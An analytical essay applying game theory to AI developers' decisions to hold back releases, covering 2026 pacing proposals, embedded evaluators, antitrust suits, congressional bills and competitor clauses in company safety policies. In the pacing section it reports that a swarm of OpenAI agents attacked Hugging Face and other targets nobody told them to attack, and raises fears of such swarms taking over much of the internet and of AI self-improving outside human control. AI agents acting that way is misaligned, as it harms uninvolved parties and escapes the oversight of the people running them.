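A developer that puts *p* at 40% should hold back, even though it thinks the rival will probably release, because holding back is worth 4 units on average and releasing is worth 3.6. But holding back would leave it with nothing 60% of the time, and a company that couldn't survive that outcome would want a higher *p* before holding back.

Now suppose that releasing alone is worth 12 instead of 6, perhaps because the first company to launch keeps most of the customers. Releasing is then worth 12*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 10*p*, which is 2 more than holding back for any value of *p*. In a single round, a developer therefore does better by releasing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, since it gets 12 rather than 10.

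The game with the 6 is an assurance game, and the game with the 12 is a prisoner's dilemma. Two executives with the same sales forecast can disagree about which game they are in because one of them subtracts more for the chance of a catastrophe. Evidence that convinces a rival of the danger can therefore make an otherwise worthless promise to hold back credible.

### When the choice comes round again

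Developers release several systems a year, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose that a company gets a payoff of 12 if it alone releases early, and that each company holds back until it sees the other release early, then releases early in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, which is lower if the company is impatient or thinks there may be no next round.

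Each side earns 10 a round while both hold back. If one cheats and its rival notices after one round, the cheater earns 12 once and 2 from then on, for a weighted average of 12(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or 12 − 10*w*. Cheating brings no gain if this average is at most 10, which means *w* is at least 0.2. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the cheater earns 12 four times, and the average becomes 12 − 10*w*⁴. Deterring cheating then requires *w*⁴ to be at least 0.2, so *w* must be at least 0.67.

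A company needs little patience to meet either figure. If a round lasts three months, a company with a weight of 0.67 values a payoff a year away at a fifth of the same payoff today, and few solvent companies are that short-sighted. The bigger threat to mutual restraint is that the race might end before anyone can retaliate.

Many people in the industry think the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead over the others. Let *q* be the chance that a cheater gains such a lead before its rival responds, and suppose the cheater then keeps earning 12 a round. Retaliation works only with probability 1 − *q*, so the weight on the round when retaliation begins has to be at least 0.2/(1 − *q*).

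| Chance that cheating wins a permanent lead | Weight needed if cheating takes one round to see | Weight needed if it takes four |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 80% or more | No weight below 1 is enough | No weight below 1 is enough |

Restraint is even harder to sustain when both companies know which round will be the last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both release early in it. Since they will do so whatever happened before, neither has anything to lose by releasing early in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain close to a decisive breakthrough, when the public needs it most, and easiest while no single release matters very much.

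*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. A rival that believed this commitment would have less reason to fear a last-minute gamble by OpenAI, but OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals qualified.

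Under permanent retaliation, if a developer misreads an ordinary update as a breach, both sides lose 8 units in every later round. In the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the most successful program, tit for tat, copied the other side's last move, so it resumed cooperating after its rival did. This kind of forgiveness limits the harm from mistakes, but it also weakens the deterrent against cheating. Repeated play doesn't guarantee restraint either, because two companies that each expect the other to release early every time will both release early.

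### When both sides reason alike

Some theorists think a developer can have a reason to hold back even in a single round where releasing alone yields 12. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for this in his *Scientific American* column in 1983 and called the idea *superrationality*. He reasoned that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, so either both will hold back or both will release. He concluded that each should hold back, because the first outcome yields 10 and the second yields 2.

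Hofstadter tried a version of this on 20 friends, each of whom made a single choice to cooperate or defect that applied to all 19 others. Six cooperated and earned $15 each, while the 14 who defected earned $43 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. He had picked these friends partly because he expected them to think clearly, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes rival companies will reason their way to restraint.

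Real rivals aren't identical, but the argument also has a weaker form. *Evidential decision theory* tells a person to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the rival's choice matches the developer's with probability *m*, the two options are worth:

- **Holding back:** 10*m*
- **Releasing:** 2*m* + 12(1 − *m*), or 12 − 10*m*

Holding back is at least as good when *m* is 0.6 or more.

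Defenders of *causal decision theory* reject this calculation because the theory counts only what an act causes. If the rival is going to hold back, the developer gets 12 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If the rival is going to release, the developer gets 2 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is better by 2 units either way. Waiting may be evidence that the rival will hold back, but it does not cause the rival to do so. A standard comparison involves an imaginary gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, where smoking itself is harmless. Giving up cigarettes would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change whether they have it.

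Evidential decision theorists reply that two evidential reasoners get 10 each, while two causal reasoners get 2 each. Causal theorists answer that this game rewards people for being irrational. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly when discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that David Lewis claimed in 1979 has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma.

A developer can mostly avoid choosing between evidential and causal decision theory, because the evidential case for holding back is hard to establish even if evidential theory is right. A record of matching choices isn't enough. Two companies that each hold back 90% of the time for unrelated reasons will match 82% of the time, though neither company's choice is evidence about the other's. The evidential argument works only if the developer's restraint raises the probability of the rival's by at least 20 percentage points.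 Companies that hire from the same pool and read the same research may be alike enough for that. But once a developer knows why it is inclined to wait, say because its safety team found a particular fault, its decision is weaker evidence about a rival with different faults. If the rival can see that the developer is waiting and can respond, the developer's choice influences the rival's, and causal decision theory takes that influence into account too.

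### What makes restraint easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to the four payoffs. The table starts from the game in which releasing alone has a payoff of 6 and changes each payoff by one unit.

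| Condition | Change | Chance of the rival holding back that the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 33% |
| Shared upside: mutual restraint pays more | 10 to 11 | 29% |
| Low advantage: releasing alone pays less | 6 to 5 | 29% |
| Low exposure: holding back alone costs less | 0 to 1 | 20% |
| Shared downside: mutual haste pays less | 2 to 1 | 20% |

The fifth condition, high trust, raises the developer's estimate of *p* without changing the threshold. In this example, a developer that wants a rival to join it in holding back does best by reducing the loss to whoever holds back first, or by showing how bad the outcome would be if both rushed. How much each of the four payoffs matters depends on the game, though. If the payoff for releasing alone were 12, a one-unit reduction in the loss from being left behind wouldn't be enough to make restraint worthwhile in a single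 round.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest that companies correct false beliefs about how hostile their rivals are, work together on shared safety problems, open more of their development to oversight, and reward high standards. Companies have already done some of this. They have tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum runs an arrangement for sharing safety information. Slowing down together is much harder because it directly costs companies money.

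### The pacing proposals of 2026

*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Amodei and Pachocki were among the signatories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually favours moving fast, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

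Amodei published a plan in September. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

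His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the other two dependent on others. This fits the payoffs fairly well, since hosting evaluators harms a company much less than slowing down while its rivals don't.

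In the November sequel, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing. He still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that under the speed limit a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint a company will accept when a rule binds everyone, although Amodei describes the 14 days as only a first experiment.

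Critics who think the danger is extreme find all of this too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 wouldn't avert the danger, and that 14 days amounts to slowing to 85. If he is right that nobody knows where the edge is, the time gained is useful only to the extent that researchers can use it to find the edge. Amodei thinks they can, because today's models show many of the faults that researchers need to study.

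ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start giving others confidence in its safety. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

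How much a developer should trust a rival's promise to hold back depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from releasing alone is 6, the rival has no motive to lie, because it does best when both sides wait. If the payoff is 12, the rival would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it, so the developer needs a way to check that it does.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

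Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. In the repeated game, if they cut the time to detect cheating from four rounds to one, the minimum weight a company must give the next round for holding back to remain worthwhile falls from 0.67 to 0.2. They could also prevent retaliation for breaches that never happened.

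Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks admit supervisors only because governments force them to. He asks who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply to work for the company, while those paid the full salary would depend on the same investors as the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. The concern has some basis, since Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and it redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of its research speed.

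A rough calculation shows how independent the evaluators have to be. Suppose the developer plans to release because it thinks there is only a 25% chance that its rival is holding back. Evaluators inside the rival then report that the rival is holding back, as they would 90% of the time if that were true.

| How often evaluators would give the same report about a cheat | Chance that the rival is holding back, given the report |
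|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 25% |

With payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, the report justifies holding back as long as the evaluators would clear a developer that had cheated no more than 60% of the time. Imperfect evaluators are therefore useful in this game, and Karpf's objection is decisive only if companies capture them almost completely. A developer that stood to gain 12 by releasing alone couldn't rely on a single report, even an honest one, and would need evaluators who stayed long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

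On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave some support to outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to which all of them report. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

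The accord creates no legal duties. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". As a means of conditional restraint, it is only a start, because it sets no limit on pace for auditors to check. The auditors would examine whether a company's controls work, which is useful against accidents and misuse, but their reports go to the company's own board, so a rival would learn little from them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

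### The antitrust problem

American law prohibits most agreements between competitors to restrict output, and an agreement to slow down looks much like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms, but condemn a few kinds, including plain limits on output, without hearing any justification. Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust statute.

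The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others working on similar models then pause too. For each version of the scheme, the table shows Felstead's view of the legal risk and how the version would affect a developer's confidence that its rivals will hold back.

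| Arrangement | Legal risk | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little | Small, since any company can change its mind |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate and more defensible | Larger, if the auditor is independent |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | Large, if it includes inspection and penalties |
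| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears | Large, for companies the law covers |

The commitments, notification, inspection and penalties that make an agreement work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that it exists. Companies could face lawsuits from private plaintiffs as well as the government. If the expected cost of lawsuits reduced the payoff from mutual restraint from 10 to 8, a developer that could get 6 by releasing alone would need to be 50% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 33%, to justify doing the same. If the payoff fell to 6, holding back would be no better than releasing even if the developer were certain of its rival's restraint.

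The first such lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September plan. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan notes that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and that they don't accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. They treat Amodei's plan as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. They also use his request for a legal waiver, and Altman's remark about not waiting for one, as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

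Rivals can act alike, or praise each other's proposals, without having agreed to anything. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone isn't enough to sustain a claim of illegal agreement, so the plaintiffs will need more than similar statements. The private talks OpenAI confirmed may help them, unless those talks covered only matters such as testing and incident reports. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public about holding back, which makes it harder for rivals to judge whether they will hold back.

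### Whether to grant an exemption

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Congress had already come close to granting something similar, as senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much wider request, for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies can discuss how to test for dangerous abilities without agreeing on when to release anything.

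Opponents question the companies' motives. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

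Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but most dislike exemptions too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathers the views of several specialists, most of whom preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies to a new law. One said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. The agencies can already tell companies in advance whether they would challenge a plan, and one specialist wanted them to do so promptly. Miller, a lawyer writing for Law360 in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument about a waiver.

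Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports. It is a weaker basis for an agreement on pace. Felstead points out that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, and that private plaintiffs can also sue. A developer that wants to slow down with its rivals therefore has good reason to prefer a law requiring the slowdown to an exemption permitting it. Such a law would also let elected politicians decide how much competition to give up.

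### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public when the plan appeared. A rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead, and mandatory audits are least burdensome for a company that already has them.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators would probably burden smaller developers more than large ones. But a waiting period for new frontier models falls mainly on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and gives those behind them time to catch up. Amodei also takes two positions that a company looking for protection usually wouldn't. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free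 to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with federal rules shouldn't shield AI companies from liability.

A proposal can also be both self-serving and right. If each company gets a payoff of 10 when all show restraint and 2 when all rush, each benefits from a pact that also makes the public safer, and that benefit makes the pact stable. But a cartel would look much the same to the public. One test is whether the companies would let somebody else decide when the slowdown ends. Another is whether they use the time to do more safety work, because otherwise they have gained only a less competitive market.

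### China

An American agreement wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says democracies mustn't let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and his plan includes both safety talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give each government some information about the other's failures, though it is far short of an agreement on the pace of development.

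If American companies slow down without China's cooperation, the time they can gain for safety work before Chinese developers catch up equals the American lead, whatever speed they choose. If they are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue as before, the Chinese would catch up after 12 months. The Americans would have made six months' worth of progress in that time, so they would have gained six months for safety work. If they slowed by only a quarter, the Chinese would need 24 months to catch up, and the gain would again be six months.

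The estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, many of them based on Chinese models, ran from three to ten months. That is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Three things could make up the difference. China could slow down too, export controls could lengthen the lead, or Chinese progress could slow because developers there had fewer new American models to learn from. The last is plausible, since rivals train on the leaders' outputs, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

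Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions. This is a good reply to the worry that a few months' delay would hand China the lead, but a less convincing defence of a slowdown lasting years. Export controls may make an agreement harder to reach, because China has little reason to trust a country that is trying to hold it back, but they also let America offer to ease them in exchange.

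### What Congress might decide instead

The public seems willing to accept a slower pace. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating AI, which the newsletter *Transformer* compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, so a developer could have to hold back a release even if it passed the developer's own break-even test. None of the proposals would override stricter state laws.

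The proposals differ in how much more control they would take from developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep writing their own. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, which answers much of Karpf's objection, and would allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Companies would then bear a larger share of the loss, which would bring their break-even risk closer to the public's.

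When releasing alone yields 12 units, releasing early is 2 units better than holding back, whatever the rival does. A legal penalty worth more than 2 units for every unapproved release would therefore make holding back the better choice, even for a developer that was sure its rival would cheat. If the government caught only half of the breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 4 units.

Companies outside American jurisdiction could still release their models, and a regulator can misjudge a model just as a developer can. It may block a system that would have drawn users away from a worse one, or approve a dangerous system because the tests missed the danger. None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until Congress acts, American developers will mostly have to decide whether to wait for one another.

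## What company safety policies say to do when a rival is less careful

Most leading AI developers publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. Some of these policies include a competitor clause, which sets out what the company may do if a rival is less careful. Williams and colleagues found language of this kind in at least six of the thirteen policies they surveyed in October 2025.

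A competitor clause works as a decision rule for when and how far a company may weaken its safeguards. The table breaks down five versions by the event that triggers the clause, the evidence the company needs, the minimum safeguards that remain, who approves the change, and what notice the public gets. The versions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of February 2025, and three stages of Anthropic's policy, ending with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

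| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024–25 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival develops or releases a system with a dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead |
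| **Evidence** | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk won't meaningfully rise | None specified | A compelling case | None specified | A comparison with rivals' abilities and safeguards |
| **Permitted change** | Lower the safeguards for that ability | Leave out some measures | Loosen restrictions substantially | Lower the required safeguards | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide recommendations |
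| **Floor** | More protective than the rival | None specified | None specified | None specified | The company's own plan |
| **Approval** | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | None specified | Consultation with governments | None specified | Chief executive and a safety officer; also the board and a trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| **Publication** | An admission of the change, and evidence that safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | None specified | The case for acting, as far as possible | An admission of the overall level of risk | A risk report, with redactions |

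### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause requires the most evidence. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has already built or released the dangerous system. In the invented example, the rival's 80% chance of releasing within a year wouldn't be enough, so OpenAI couldn't use the clause to justify releasing first because somebody else soon will. OpenAI must also conclude that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Together, these conditions cover all the claims that Williams and colleagues want a company to establish before it matches a careless rival.

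The floor doesn't guarantee lower risk, because it compares only safeguards. Suppose the rival's filters miss 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's miss 15%, but OpenAI's model is more capable and twice as likely to turn a missed request into real harm. OpenAI has the better filters, yet each dangerous request to its model is 50% more likely to end in harm (0.15 × 2 against 0.20 × 1). The condition about overall risk should catch such a case, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. The clause also sets no date for restoring the original safeguards. If the rival improved, OpenAI would only have to stay ahead of it.

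Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. Before each release of a model with dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. One of the four things OpenAI lists for the group to consider is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models with the same abilities and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could decide that modest safeguards are sufficient partly because a rival's model is already available. In that case OpenAI wouldn't be adjusting its requirements, so it would presumably not have to announce anything or show that it was still more protective than the rival.

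OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside management has to agree before OpenAI lowers a safeguard.

The clause covers OpenAI's two levels of danger, High and Critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". That is a fair reading of the clause. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it doesn't explain which rule would apply if a rival released such a model first.

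In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has no competitor clause. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough further safeguards. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from one incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

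The new legal framework leaves the old clause in place and adds a second test. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard because of a rival, the model would still have to pose an acceptable risk under the new framework, which makes no exception for competition from a rival. The protection this gives depends on what OpenAI accepts, since the company defines the risk tiers and makes what it calls a holistic judgement about them.

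OpenAI has been slow to revise the older framework. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. In September it confirmed the Critical rating under the same framework, in *Path to Astra*.

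### Google DeepMind and policies with moving baselines

Google DeepMind's language is much looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same. In the September 2025 version, it still described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

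This reasoning works best for protecting model weights from theft. If five companies have equally dangerous models and four have excellent security, a capable thief will steal from the fifth. The reasoning fits alignment much less well, because a misaligned system inside Google is dangerous whatever other companies do with theirs. Yet the passage about adoption applies to the framework's measures in general. It also doesn't specify how many other companies have to fall short, or by how much, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on it.

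Other companies take rivals into account in how they define a dangerous model. Amazon's 2025 framework counts a model as critical if it gives a non-expert materially more help with making a weapon of mass destruction than other publicly available research or tools do. Microsoft's considers how much a model adds to tools that people can already get, and specifically mentions open-weight models. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Under all three, a rival's release can keep a company's own model below the danger threshold, so the safeguards tied to that threshold never apply and the company doesn't have to lower them.

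Suppose a novice has a 0.5% chance of making a weapon without AI, 1% with the best public models and 1.1% with the company's new model. The new model raises the chance by a tenth compared with the best public models, but more than doubles it compared with using no AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of this problem by fixing the date of the comparison. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. A careless rival can't change either comparison. But with a fixed date, a company may end up putting strict safeguards on abilities that have become available everywhere. A competitor clause lets it drop those safeguards openly, which is better than letting the threshold drift unannounced.

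### How Anthropic's exception became the normal case

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't build the safeguards its models needed. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency. If an actor such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions. It would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could. An ordinary competitor with poor filters wouldn't have triggered the exception.

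The October 2024 version replaced this with a clause about competitors. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic thus assumed that matching the rival adds little risk, which Williams and colleagues want a company to prove.

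Until early 2026, this was an exception to a strict rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that rule. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. An appendix sets out when competitors' actions would lead it to follow them, or to delay.

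In the first list, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards include filters at least as robust as its original classifiers. It also promises equally strong protections against novel weapons, and it plans to keep records of all critical AI development inside the company and search them for signs of trouble. Under the policy as written, Anthropic would keep its biological filters even if a rival dropped its own.

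Anthropic is much more cautious in what it promises about the most advanced systems. For AI that can automate research, its industry-wide list includes a strong argument that not even users backed by leading states, or the company's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research but doesn't guarantee how safe such a model would be.

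Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) described as a clarification. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of the company's directors. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons.

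Two of the three scenarios in the appendix apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those past the threshold for automated research. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both changed the definition of that threshold. A model passes it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Under version 3.4, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to it.

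If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restored the old pace, then AI would have doubled the speed of research. The model still wouldn't count as highly capable. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. That aim is sensible, but it is awkward for a company to narrow a threshold in July and tell investors by November that it might soon cross it.

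### The three scenarios in Appendix A

In the first scenario, Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic promises in this case to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

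This promise resembles the front-runner's pause that Bostrom found attractive, and it has the same weakness, since the leading companies are only weeks or months apart. It is also easier to end the wait than to trigger it, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before it has to wait but can stop once it no longer believes it has one. If a rival had a 31% chance of releasing during a three-month delay, as in the earlier example, the promise would probably never take effect.

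In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection and to delay until it can.

This condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor, so the promise does not apply if even one is careless. Even if all of them are careful, Anthropic needs strong evidence about each. Suppose it has an 80% chance of obtaining that evidence for any one competitor, and these chances are independent. It then has a 51% chance of obtaining the evidence for all of them if there are three competitors, and a 33% chance if there are five.

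The third scenario applies to models of any ability and commits Anthropic to less. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. That may be enough for a cheap safeguard, such as a filter that adds 1% to computing costs. But a company in a hurry will be tempted to put off a safeguard that takes months of work, and this commitment leaves Anthropic free to do so.

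### The case that no scenario covers

None of the three scenarios covers a careless rival at the same level as Anthropic, though Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The first applies only if Anthropic is in the lead, and the second only if all its competitors are careful. The third requires the rival to have a better safeguard, which a careless rival probably lacks.

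| Competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Has Anthropic promised to delay if its safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|
| None, and the evidence is clear | Yes, up to its own industry-wide standard |
| Some, all of them demonstrably careful | Yes, up to the competitors' standard |
| One careful and one careless | No |
| One, and it is careless | No |
| One, and nobody can tell how careful it is | No |

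In the last three rows, Anthropic can still hold back. It writes in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover. But a rival can't base its plans on that, because Anthropic could consider a pause and still decide against it.

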